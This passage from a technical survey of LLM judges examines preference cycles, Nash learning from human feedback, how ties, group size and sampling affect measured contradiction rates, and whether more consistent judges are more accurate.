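The cycles themselves may bring little benefit, partly because the training method averages each answer's preference scores against the policy's other answers. In an evenly balanced cycle, every average is zero, just as every advantage is zero under GRPO. A later paper, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), explicitly separates the transitive and cyclic parts of a preference.

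### Training a policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues propose a training goal that still makes sense when no answer is best. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy:

best policy = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In the three-criteria example, a policy that always gives answer A loses to one that always gives B, which loses to one that always gives C, which loses to the one that always gives A. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins as often as it loses against each of them.

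During training, the current policy generates one answer, and a blend of the current policy and the original model generates another. A preference model estimates the chance that the first is better. The reward is this estimate minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Munos and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a version of this method converges to a single equilibrium.

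They argue that the Nash policy represents diverse tastes better than a single reward does. In one example, three groups of people have conflicting tastes, and one group is slightly smaller than the others. A Bradley–Terry reward is then slightly higher for one answer, so a policy that maximises it gives only that answer. The Nash policy still gives each of the three answers about a third of the time.

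When PaLM 2 judged text summaries, the best Nash policy beat a conventionally trained one in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that the two methods used different reward and preference models, so this doesn't show that Nash learning is better. The result also doesn't depend on cyclic preferences, because the same policy beat every other policy in the test.

Their table of results contains a cycle, but the margins are so small that it could easily be noise. The conventional policy beat one trained by self-play 51.1% of the time, the self-play policy beat one of the Nash policies 50.1% of the time, and that Nash policy beat the conventional one 50.1% of the time.

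Later work has focused on making this training stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play may be unstable and adds a step to stabilise it.

Nash learning treats the preference model's cycles as real preferences. If the cycles come from errors in that model, the policy may keep giving worse answers only because the model wrongly ranks them above another answer.

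### Why a developer may still want a ranking

For most purposes, someone has to choose. A leaderboard puts one model first, and a user normally sees one answer. A developer who accepts that A, B and C form a cycle still needs a way to pick among them.

The three-criteria example is also less troubling than it looks, because the cycle appears only when the judge counts the criteria an answer wins and ignores the margins. A beats C by one point on accuracy and one on clarity, but loses by two on brevity. Each answer's scores add up to 6, so a judge that added them would declare a three-way tie. If accuracy counted double, the totals would be 9 for A, 8 for C and 7 for B.

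Tversky studied judges that compare options one criterion at a time and add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more criteria, cycles are impossible only if each advantage is proportional to the difference in scores, so that a gap of two points counts exactly twice as much as a gap of one. With a single criterion, cycles are impossible. A developer can therefore make such cycles less likely by giving the judge explicit weights or asking about one quality at a time.

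People don't always defend their cycles. When one participant in a second experiment by Tversky saw his own cycles, he said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But after he heard the rule that would explain them, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

### How to recognise a real cycle

A real cycle should keep returning in the same direction on reruns and order swaps, and how often it returns helps to separate the explanations. These limits follow from the definitions, assuming that the developer randomises the order of the answers and that errors are independent:

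- If all three comparisons are coin tosses, a given cycle returns on one run in eight.
- If the judge picks a new ranking for each comparison, like the adviser changing classrooms, the cycle returns on at most 8 runs in 27, or about 30%.
- If the judge has one fixed ranking and follows it more often than not on every pair, the cycle returns on less than half of runs, because at least one verdict has to go against the ranking each time.

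A cycle that reappears in most new runs is therefore strong evidence against all three. The run that first revealed the cycle shouldn't count, since the developer chose the group because it had a cycle in that run.

A stable cycle could still come from a fixed flaw in how the judge compares answers. To check, the developer can ask the judge to compare the answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity separately. If the cycle comes from combining criteria, it should disappear when the judge considers only one. This test should count only true cycles, not contradictions that involve ties, because narrower questions may make those more common.

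Two studies of AI judges have done parts of this test. Xu and colleagues averaged the results from both answer orders and still found a few cycles, but an average doesn't show whether the same cycle would recur on a new run. Brocai and Becker required the same winner in both orders and found no measurable rate of cycles. However, half of their test used reading passages that differed mainly in how easy they were to understand, so there was little chance for criteria to conflict.

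## How group size, ties and sampling change the measured rate

A judge's conflict rate can vary widely depending on how researchers measure it. For example, a judge that randomly reverses 2.3% of its verdicts produces a cycle in about 2% of groups of three answers and 38% of groups of eight. How researchers treat ties and choose answers can matter as much, so published rates are rarely comparable.

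### Group size

Larger groups have higher conflict rates because they contain more sets of three answers, any of which can form a cycle. A useful yardstick is the coin-tossing judge, whose rate of 62.5% in groups of four is one case of a general formula. Of the 2^(G(G−1)/2) possible sets of verdicts on G answers, only G! match a ranking, and the rest contain a cycle:

conflict rate of a coin-tossing judge = 1 − G! / 2^(G(G−1)/2)

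The next table compares this judge with one that reverses 2.3% of its verdicts at random, using the formula from the random-error model.

| Answers in the group | Comparisons | Coin-tossing judge | Judge that reverses 2.3% of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 6 | 62.5% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 10 | 88.3% | 12.9% |
| 6 | 15 | 97.8% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 28 | 99.98% | 38.5% |

A conflict rate of 20% implies that the judge reverses about 2% of its verdicts if the groups have six answers, but nearly 8% if they have four.

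Liu and colleagues use groups of four for all their published rates for this reason. But they describe groups of up to eight as typical in training, and there is no reliable way to convert rates between group sizes. The last column of the table assumes that every verdict is equally likely to flip, which isn't true of real judges.

Without that assumption, the share of groups of eight that contain a cycle can vary widely. A group of eight contains 70 sets of four, and a single cyclic triple appears in five of them. If 6.7% of all sets of four contain a cycle, each group of eight has 4.7 such sets on average. If no group has more than one cyclic triple, about 94% of the groups contain a cycle. If the cycles cluster in a few groups, the share is far lower.

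A developer should therefore measure the rate at the group size used in training. Comparing every pair in groups of eight also gives the rate for groups of four, averaged over the 70 sets of four in each group. The transitivity score s_tran(K) is likewise an average over sets of K items. When Liu, Guo and colleagues increased K on a collection of summaries, the scores fell and the gaps between models widened. Models that did well on sets of three rarely did badly on sets of five, so the larger sets mainly made the differences easier to see.

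### Counting prompts or triples

The share of triples that are cyclic is easier to compare across group sizes. Three answers form a cycle if the verdict between the best and the worst is the only wrong one or the only right one. If each verdict flips with probability q, the chance of a cycle is (1 − q)²q + q²(1 − q), which simplifies to q(1 − q) and doesn't depend on group size. For real judges, the share doesn't depend on group size on average either, as long as the answers come from the same source, because a random triple from a group of eight is no different from a random triple from a group of four.

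Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, report both shares for the same verdicts. They used SummEval, a data set of 100 documents with summaries from 16 systems. To save money, they used only 30 documents and eight systems, which cut the number of triples per document from 560 to 56. Four judges compared every pair three times on each of four criteria: coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The judges had to pick a winner each time.

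Across the judges and criteria, only 0.8 to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but 33 to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. The table gives the results for coherence. Its last column, which is not from the paper, is the share of documents that would have a cycle if the judge's errors were equally likely on every pair and produced the same share of cyclic triples.

| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle | Documents expected with uniform errors |
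|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 38% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 60% |

Gupta and Kumar argue that the low share of cyclic triples hides widespread inconsistency. Much of the gap between the share of triples and the share of documents comes from the group size, since one cyclic triple out of 56 is enough to count a document as inconsistent. Llama had 13 or 14 cyclic triples across ten documents, with no more than two in any document. Using all 16 systems would have raised the share of inconsistent documents even if the judge were no worse. With uniform errors, Llama's expected share would rise from 16% to 57%.

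Together, the two shares also give some indication of how far apart in the ranking the wrongly judged answers were. A wrong verdict creates more cyclic triples the further apart the two answers are. For three of the four judges, the cycles affected more documents than they would if errors were equally likely for every pair, which suggests that most of the errors were between answers close together. With only 30 documents, the difference is reasonably clear for Llama and GPT-4o mini but could be chance for Qwen.

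Mistral had the opposite pattern because of one document in which 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. The maximum for eight answers is 20, and a judge choosing at random would average 14. That document accounted for about a quarter of Mistral's cyclic triples on coherence.

The paper's results contradict its statement that the median document had no cycles for any judge. In eight of the 16 combinations of judge and criterion, more than half of the documents had a cycle, so the median can't be zero. The paper's table gives a median of 1.8%, or one triple in 56, for both Qwen and Mistral on coherence. But exactly half of the documents had a cycle in both cases, so the middle two values were 0 and 1.8%, and the usual median would be 0.9%.

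The choice of unit can change a study's conclusions. Gupta and Kumar conclude that reliability depends more on the criterion than on the judge, citing the cycles as well as a separate test of the judges' scores against human ratings. But the share of cyclic triples ranges from 1.6% for the best judge to 3.5% for the worst, averaged over the criteria, and only from 2.1% for the best criterion to 2.9% for the worst, averaged over the judges. By this count, the judge matters more. If documents are the unit, the two ranges are about equally wide.

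A study that counts triples must also decide which ones to include. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, but it classes some triples as "not testable". If B beats both A and C, or loses to both, for example, the verdict between A and C can't complete a cycle.

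If the reported rates leave out all such triples, they are much higher than rates based on every triple. Leaving them out removes no cycles, but it removes two-thirds of the consistent triples when the answers are in random order. A judge that chose at random would then have a rate of 50% instead of 25%. GPT-4o's 4.7% would correspond to about 1.6% of all triples, and Gemini's 15.3% to about 5.7%.

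### Ties

The conflict rate ignores ties, while the Non-Transitivity Ratio and Xu and colleagues' measure count contradictions that involve ties. More ties can therefore lower one measure and raise another.

Suppose a judge declares a tie with probability t and otherwise picks the winner by coin toss. Three answers form a cycle with probability (1 − t)³/4. Counting contradictions that involve ties adds 3t(1 − t)²/2 for triples with one tie and 3t²(1 − t) for triples with two.

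| Share of verdicts that are ties | Triples with a cycle | Triples with any contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 8% | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| 33% | 7.4% | 51.9% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 59.4% |

The 8% row matches the Alibaba team's data, in which 92% of comparisons had a winner. If 8% of verdicts are ties, the conflict rate for a judge that chooses at random falls from 62.5% to about 53% in groups of four. If a third are ties, it falls to 25.5%.

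The chance level is much higher when contradictions involving ties count. A judge that picked at random between a win, a loss and a tie would contradict itself in 89.7% of sets of four and 99.1% of sets of five. The rates that Wang and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-70B, 7.2% and 15.2%, are therefore much further below chance than they appear when compared with a conflict rate.

The original formula for the coefficient of consistency also doesn't work with ties. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that, among four items, at most two of the four triples can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be when ties are allowed. The tied ring, a cycle of four answers plus two ties, reaches that maximum. The formula would give it a coefficient of −1, although the minimum is supposed to be 0.

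The Alibaba team measured its lowest conflict rate, 2.3%, with the prompt that favoured ties. A prompt with the same criteria that told the judge to look for a winner had a rate of 5.7%. If the extra ties fell on pairs at random, about a quarter of the verdicts would have to become ties to cause that drop. Fewer would be enough if the judge declared ties mostly on pairs that would otherwise have been part of cycles. In either case, the lower rate isn't evidence that the judge's remaining preferences are more coherent.

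Xu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since they report that letting the judge declare ties made it less transitive. They tested this with GPT-4-Turbo on their closest set of models, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The table shows how many of the 805 prompts had a violation, first when near-even preferences counted as ties and then when they did not.

| Instructions | With the tie band | Without it |
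|---|---|---|
| Must pick a winner | 153 | 47 |
| May declare a tie | 144 | 92 |
| Must pick a winner, with checklist | 177 | 52 |
| May declare a tie, with checklist | 193 | 139 |

The large increases are all in the second count, and how Xu and colleagues count ties probably explains much of them. Of the 14 patterns they class as violations, 12 include at least one tie. When the judge had to pick a winner, exact ties were very rare, so without the band nearly all violations were cycles. Letting the judge declare ties made the other 12 patterns possible. The first count already included many near-ties, and it changed much less.

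This would reconcile the two studies, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. Xu and colleagues don't separate cycles from other violations in the runs that allowed ties. The two teams also used different judges and instructions, and only Xu and colleagues asked for written reasoning in this test.

It is better to report each kind of contradiction separately, as Brocai and Becker do. When GPT-5.4 nano compared student essays, its measured rate of cycles was 0%. In 4.9% of triples, A beat B and B beat C but A tied with C. In another 10.7%, A tied with B and B tied with C but A and C didn't tie. The same verdicts therefore give a contradiction rate of 0% or 15.6%, depending on whether contradictions involving ties are counted.

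### Which answers the judge compares

Judges tend to contradict themselves more often when the answers are close in quality, so a conflict rate depends on the answers being compared as well as on the judge.

Published test sets differ widely in how much their answers vary in quality. RewardBench 2 puts one good answer with three rejected ones. Wang and colleagues balanced their data so that every score level had the same number of answers, which probably spread quality more widely than in a natural sample. In training, all the answers in a group come from one policy and may be much closer in quality.

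The choice of prompts also affects the measured rate. Brocai and Becker note that when prompts are too easy or too hard for the models, the answers are all good or all bad, and the judge has only small differences to compare. They recommend choosing prompts that produce answers of varying quality. This makes it easier to rank models, but a developer who wants to know how often contradictions will occur in training should use the training prompts and the policy's own answers. The developer may also need to repeat the measurement, since the answers change as the policy learns.

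### How the judge is run

The number of times the developer asks the judge about each pair, and the order in which the two items appear, affect what the rate measures. Asking once per pair, in random order, gives the rate that would occur in a training run that also uses single calls. Taking the majority verdict over many calls in both orders gives a result closer to the judge's stable preferences.

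Collecting several calls per pair makes it possible to estimate both. To simulate using only one call per pair, Xu and colleagues randomly drew one of the four calls they had collected for each pair and recalculated the results, repeating this 50 times. Their measure of inconsistency between the win rates of whole models rose from 0.00040 to an average of 0.00054.

Temperature can also affect the rate. Liu, Guo and colleagues read the judge's probabilities and took the more likely answer, which removes the randomness of sampling, as a temperature of zero does. They then ran the judges ten times with written reasoning at a temperature of 0.7. On all three data sets, models whose verdicts agreed more often across these runs were also more transitive. They didn't test how the conflict rate changes with temperature, but a rate measured at zero may be too low for a judge that runs at 0.7.

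### How many prompts are enough

A conflict rate is a proportion, so the usual formula gives an approximate 95% interval:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of prompts)

If 6.7% of 1,000 prompts have a cycle, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 5.2% and 8.2%. The formula is unreliable for rates close to zero. When a study finds no cycles in n prompts, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, so a judge with no cycles on 300 prompts could still have a conflict rate of 1%.

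Comparing two judges takes more data. If the judges see different prompts, a researcher needs about 2,200 prompts per judge to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 7% at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 6.3% from 6.7%, the rates for two of the Alibaba team's judge prompts, would take about 60,000 per judge.

Comparing two judges usually takes fewer prompts when both see the same prompts and answers, because the same groups of answers tend to be hard for both. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 prompts, one judge has cycles on 50 and the other on 70, with 30 prompts in common. An unpaired test, which ignores the overlap, gives a p-value of about 0.06. McNemar's test, which Brocai and Becker use to compare judges, uses only the prompts where the judges differ. Here, the first judge alone has cycles on 20 prompts and the second alone on 40. If the judges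 were equally consistent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time. A researcher who compares many judges must also correct for the number of tests, as Brocai and Becker do.

When the measure is a share of triples, the simple formula understates the uncertainty. Triples from the same prompt share answers and verdicts, so one wrong verdict can create several cycles. Mistral's 4.1% rate in the SummEval study came from 1,680 triples across 30 documents. The margin is about 1 point if every triple is treated as independent, but at least 2 points if only the documents are. Leaving out the worst document lowers the rate to 3.2%.

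The standard solution is a bootstrap that resamples prompts. It randomly draws as many prompts as the data contains, with repeats allowed, keeps all the verdicts for each prompt together, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval.

The same caution applies to larger sets. Wang and colleagues collected enough comparisons for 7,200 sets of four answers, but from only 580 questions. Llama-3.1-70B's rate of 7.2% has a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points if all the sets are independent, but 2.1 points if the sets for each question always give the same result.

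Liu, Guo and colleagues sample up to 1,000 sets of answers and use the simple formula to justify that number. The formula gives a margin of at most 3.1 points, but this covers only the error from sampling some of the available sets instead of using them all, not the error from the choice of prompts. One of their data sets had only 21 search questions, with 20 documents for each. Each question has 15,504 possible sets of five documents, but sampling more of them can't make up for the small number of questions.

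### When comparing every pair costs too much

Comparing every pair among 16 answers to one prompt takes 120 comparisons. A developer could use the same number to test 40 random triples, each from a different prompt. This gives a fair estimate of the share of cyclic triples and covers many more prompts, which helps when the judge's error rate is much higher on some prompts than on others. If the error rate is similar on all prompts, comparing all 16 answers to one prompt can be better, because each comparison belongs to 14 triples.

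Random triples can't be used to measure how many whole groups contain a cycle, and they miss longer cycles that exist only because of ties. The developer must also choose the triples before seeing any verdicts. Data from a sorting program, for example, is unsuitable because the program skips some comparisons that might have completed a cycle.

If groups vary in size, it is usually better to calculate the share of cyclic triples for each prompt and then average those shares. Otherwise a group of 16, with 560 triples, would count ten times as much as a group of eight, with 56.

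### What to report

A published contradiction rate should come with:

- the judge's exact version, instructions and temperature, and whether it reasons in writing
- the source of the prompts and answers, and the number of answers per group
- the number of calls per pair, the order of the answers, and the rule for combining verdicts
- the share of verdicts that are ties, with cycles and contradictions involving ties counted separately
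- both the share of prompts with a cycle and the average share of cyclic triples per prompt, next to the values for a coin-tossing judge
- the number of prompts, and an interval based on resampling them
- for comparisons between judges, a paired test on the same prompts and answers
- the individual verdicts, so that other researchers can calculate a different measure

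## Whether judges that contradict themselves less are more accurate

A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, but it is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. Sceptics conclude that consistency and accuracy are separate properties, and that a developer who picks the judge with the lowest contradiction rate may be picking the one with the strongest bias.

Contradictions set a minimum on a judge's errors. If four answers have a true order, a cycle among them means that at least one of the six verdicts is wrong. A conflict rate of 6.7% therefore means that at least 1.1% of the verdicts are wrong. Qwen3-32B had this conflict rate but missed the better answer far more often, so the minimum is a weak guarantee of accuracy.

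Feng and colleagues make the same argument for their violation score, the smallest number of verdicts that must change to fit a ranking. On their harder questions, each judge gave 30 verdicts per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 4.08 means that at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B's score of 8.87 means that at least 30% were. The score doesn't put an upper limit on wrong verdicts, because a judge that scores 0 could have ranked every group of answers backwards.

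The same arithmetic limits how inconsistent a very accurate judge can be. If it gets 1% of its verdicts wrong, at most 6% of groups of four can contain a cycle. But a consistent judge can have any level of accuracy.

Whether judges with fewer cycles are more accurate depends on how the judges differ. If some are noisier than others, the noisier ones will have more cycles and more errors. If they differ mainly in their biases, the number of cycles will be a poor guide to their accuracy.

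### Comparisons between judges

The best evidence for a link comes from Feng and colleagues. They compared 13 judges' contradiction scores with their error rates on 599 questions from RewardBench 2 and on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the wrong answer is written to look appealing. Both sets have known winners. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the judges on two measures and equal 1 when the orders are identical.

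| Error rate on | Correlation with instability | Correlation with violation score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.890 | 0.879 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 0.802 | 0.791 |

These correlations are strong, but 13 judges is a small sample. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 0.97 for the highest correlation.

However, this result is mostly about order swaps. Instability counts only order swaps, and they make up most of the violation score. The violation score also includes cycles, but its correlation with accuracy is slightly lower than instability's on both test sets. If cycles added information about accuracy, its correlation should be higher.

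Stronger models also tend to contradict themselves less. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the steadiest of the 13 judges, while Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku were among the least steady. But the small Qwen3-4B changed its verdict after an order swap on 38.8% of the harder pairs, less often than GPT-5 Chat (43.6%) and Qwen3-30B (41.3%), a larger model from the same family.

GPT-5 Chat's instability also varied by type of question, from 28.7% on mathematics to 58.3% on questions that test whether an answer stays on topic. A single consistency score can therefore be a poor guide to how the judge will do on a particular kind of prompt.

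A correlation across models also doesn't show that consistency makes a judge more accurate. A more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate because it understands the answers better. In that case, making a weak model more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

Studies that count only cycles have found weaker links between consistency and accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral-7B, for example, produced few cycles in the tests described earlier but were poor judges.

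### What the jury study correlates

*Who can we trust?* reports a correlation of 90.3% between judges' reliability and how rarely their comparisons form cycles, but "reliability" here doesn't mean agreement with people.

The study used a jury of eight small open models, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. They compared every pair of summaries for each article in SummEval, and the researchers recorded the probability that each judge gave to each outcome. They then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model with one extra number, σ, for each judge:

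P(judge k prefers answer i to answer j) = 1 / (1 + e^−((s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

Here s_i is the quality of answer i, which is the same for all judges. The larger a judge's σ, the less its probabilities respond to differences in quality, so a judge with a large σ gives probabilities close to 50% even when the gap is wide. The program estimates the qualities and the σ values together from the judges' verdicts alone, and the study calls 1/σ the judge's reliability.

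The 90.3% is therefore a correlation between two measures of the same verdicts, neither of which uses human labels. Some correlation is almost inevitable, because a judge whose probabilities are close to 50% will have a large σ and will tend to produce more cycles.

The study does compare reliability with human ratings separately, and those correlations are lower:

| Data set | Reliability and freedom from cycles | Reliability and agreement with people |
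|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| Topical-Chat (replies in a conversation) | 93.1% | 67.4% |

The paper doesn't report the correlation that matters most here, between freedom from cycles and agreement with people. The two correlations it does report imply only that this one lies between 0.35 and 0.95 on SummEval and between 0.36 and 0.90 on Topical-Chat. Those ranges don't account for sampling error, which is large with only eight judges. The correlation reported as 72.2%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.95.

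The cycle rate in this study may also include order effects. When the judges compared how engaging replies were on Topical-Chat, their cycle rate averaged 0.44. Each group has six replies, which form 20 triples. If every pair has at most one winner, no more than eight triples can be cyclic, so the rate can't exceed 0.40. Most likely, the researchers counted cycles before averaging the two orders. Two replies could then each beat the other, and position bias alone could create cycles.

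Giving more weight to the judges with higher reliability slightly raised the average correlation between the jury's rankings and human ratings, from 0.494 to 0.505 on SummEval and from 0.585 to 0.599 on Topical-Chat. Gemma-2-9B, the best of the eight judges, alone scored 0.504 on SummEval and up to 0.637 on Topical-Chat. A developer who already knew which judge was best would have gained little or nothing from the jury, but identifying the best judge requires human labels.

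*Who can we trust?* also concedes the sceptics' main point, that its method cannot distinguish biased judges from accurate ones if most of the judges share a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### Reruns reveal less than order swaps

Norman and colleagues provide a clearer test because they measured reruns, order swaps and accuracy for the same judges, though they didn't count cycles. They used comparisons from MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

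Their main measure of accuracy is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The test–retest score, which also corrects for chance, measures how well a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same pairs again in the same order.

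Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest score on MT-Bench, 0.992, yet it changed 18.9% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. It did worse on the harder JudgeBench:

| Judge, on JudgeBench | Test–retest score | Verdicts that changed after an order swap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
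| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |
| GLM-5 | 0.840 | 22.7% | 0.596 |

Repeatability on reruns doesn't distinguish Qwen 3 8B from Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Qwen is among the least accurate judges in the study and Gemini is among the most accurate. MiniMax M2.7 is much less repeatable than Qwen but far more accurate.

The published tables allow the same comparison for all 17 judges that took both consistency tests. These correlations are not in the paper:

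| Correlation with kappa | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest score | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Share of verdicts that changed after an order swap | −0.74 | −0.89 |

Excluding Qwen 3 8B raises the correlation between repeatability across reruns and accuracy on JudgeBench from 0.32 to about 0.60. Repeatability is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but one judge that gives repeatable, biased verdicts can hide the relationship.

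Part of the link between changing verdicts after an order swap and making errors is automatic. When one answer is correct and the judge changes its verdict after a swap, at least one of its two verdicts must be wrong. Qwen changes its verdict on 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs, so its error rate averaged over the two orders must be at least 18.4%. Across the judges, this minimum is between a quarter and three-fifths of the measured error rate. Most judges must therefore also make many mistakes that they repeat in both orders.

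Qwen picked the correct answer in 64.5% of the JudgeBench comparisons. If its average accuracy over both orders was the same, and it declared no ties, it was right on about 73% of the pairs where it chose the same answer in both orders. On the other pairs, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. A developer could find doubtful verdicts by swapping the order of the answers, but more than a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

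Consistency is also a weaker guide to accuracy when the two are measured on different kinds of task. Across the 17 judges, the share of verdicts that changed after a swap on MT-Bench correlates at −0.54 with kappa on JudgeBench, compared with −0.89 when both measures come from JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 judges on MT-Bench but came 20th on JudgeBench. Its rate of changed verdicts rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, so a swap test on JudgeBench would have revealed the problem.

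The sceptics' example of a judge that rewards length seems extreme for current models. All 21 judges that Norman and colleagues studied had a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. They caution that they used only one set of instructions and one way of measuring the bias. The low correlations also don't rule out other consistent biases.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar gap between repeatability and accuracy with separate scores. Two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times each, and nine people scored the same answers:

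| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points |

The more repeatable judge was further from the human scores. It overrated the answers by 23 points on average, and its scores for mathematics answers had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.026). Noise in the human scores can't explain this, because the nine people's scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.967 on average).

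Two judges are too few to establish a general relationship, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If most of the answers were poor, their human scores may have covered a narrow range, which would lower the correlations. The experiment also provides no evidence about cycles, because scoring answers separately always produces a ranking.

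### The same judge with different instructions

Comparing different models mixes consistency with general ability. The four sets of instructions that Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B avoid this problem. The table sets the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 beside its conflict rates:

| Instructions | Accuracy | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed criteria, prefer a clear winner | 85.7% | 6.7% |
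| No criteria, prefer a clear winner | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| Safety first, prefer a clear winner | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| Safety first, declare a tie when in doubt | 76.8% | 2.3% |

Accuracy and conflict rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. Feng and colleagues found the opposite across models. The correlation also seems inconsistent with Liu and colleagues' claim that accuracy and stability are "orthogonal" dimensions, since orthogonal measures would have a correlation near zero.

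Four points are very few, and most of the spread comes from the last one. The conflict rates for the first three sets of instructions are so close that chance could easily explain the differences.

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they use the same criteria. Liu and colleagues explain that the cautious judge has fewer cycles because it declares more ties. The extra ties also appear to lower its accuracy. According to a caption in the later version of the paper, accuracy excludes ties, but the paper's algorithm divides correct verdicts by all comparisons, so every tie counts as incorrect.

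The cautious judge may therefore have been no worse at comparing answers. Suppose it declared ties on 10% of the comparisons with a known winner, and the decisive version declared none. The cautious judge would then have named a winner in 90 of every 100 comparisons and been right in 76.8 of them, an accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 82.0% for the decisive version. If it had declared ties on only about 6% of the comparisons, the two versions would have been equally accurate when they named a winner.

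The experiment is good evidence that a developer can lower the conflict rate without improving the judge's verdicts, but poor evidence that more accurate judges contradict themselves more. A fairer test would give half a point for a tie, or compare accuracy only on pairs where both versions named a winner.

### Whether making a judge more consistent makes it more accurate

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a judge more consistent by removing contradictory verdicts from its training data. Many small judges learn by imitating a larger one, and the researchers suspected that the small judges also learn its contradictions.

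They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 models to the AlpacaEval prompts, in both orders. For each prompt, they built a preference graph and searched it for components that violated transitivity. In each such component, they ranked the answers by number of wins and deleted any training verdict that disagreed with the ranking, which left about 80% of the data. They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the full data and another on the cleaned data, and tested both on answers from seven other models.

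| Measure | Full data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers caught in a transitivity violation | 64.28% | 50.50% |
| Agreement with people | baseline | 0.6 points higher |
| Spearman correlation with people | baseline | 0.01 higher |

The judge became much more consistent but hardly more accurate. If Yu and colleagues tested these judges on the same 2,500 human-labelled comparisons they used to choose the large model, each agreement figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gain of 0.6 points could be chance.

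The violation rates are so high partly because of how violations are counted. Each rate is the share of answers, not prompts, in a component with a violation, and a tie is treated as an arrow in both directions. If A beats B but both tie with C, all three answers count. A pair also counts as a tie if the judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, and the cleaning removes at least one of those two verdicts. The improvement may therefore come as much from removing order effects as from removing cycles.

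The gain in accuracy may also be larger than measured, because the human labels are noisy. People agreed with each other on only about 66% of these comparisons, and Qwen2.5-Max already agreed with them on 68.9%, so a judge that made fewer mistakes might not match the labels much more often.

Liu, Guo and colleagues replaced contradictory labels in the training data instead of deleting them, which also made a judge more transitive without bringing its verdicts closer to those of human raters. In both experiments, training made the judge's verdicts more consistent but did little to improve how well they matched people's preferences.

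Removing order effects has produced larger gains. When Wang, Zhang and Choi combined Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities from both orders, its accuracy on RewardBench rose by 16 points.

*Who can we trust?* reports similar evidence but explains it differently. The researchers ranked the summaries twice, by average win probability and with a Bradley–Terry fit. The Bradley–Terry fit raised the correlation with human ratings, averaged over the eight judges, from 0.349 to 0.386 on SummEval and from 0.369 to 0.405 on Topical-Chat. The researchers attribute the gain to forcing the verdicts into a single ranking.

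That can't be the reason when the judge has compared every pair. The Bradley–Terry fit gives each answer a strength that reproduces its average win probability, so an answer with a higher average always gets a higher strength. Both methods must therefore rank the answers the same way if they use the same probabilities. The difference most likely arises because the researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over the two presentation orders before the fit, but apparently not before calculating the simple averages.

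Averaging verdicts over both answer orders helps because it cancels position bias, which favours one answer in the first order and the other in the second. Deleting a cycle is harder to get right, since the cycle doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Neither method can correct a bias that favours the same answer in both orders, such as a preference for confident but false answers.

### How often people contradict themselves

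Feng and colleagues also gave their test to people. The table compares the share of pairs on which the verdict changed after an order swap:

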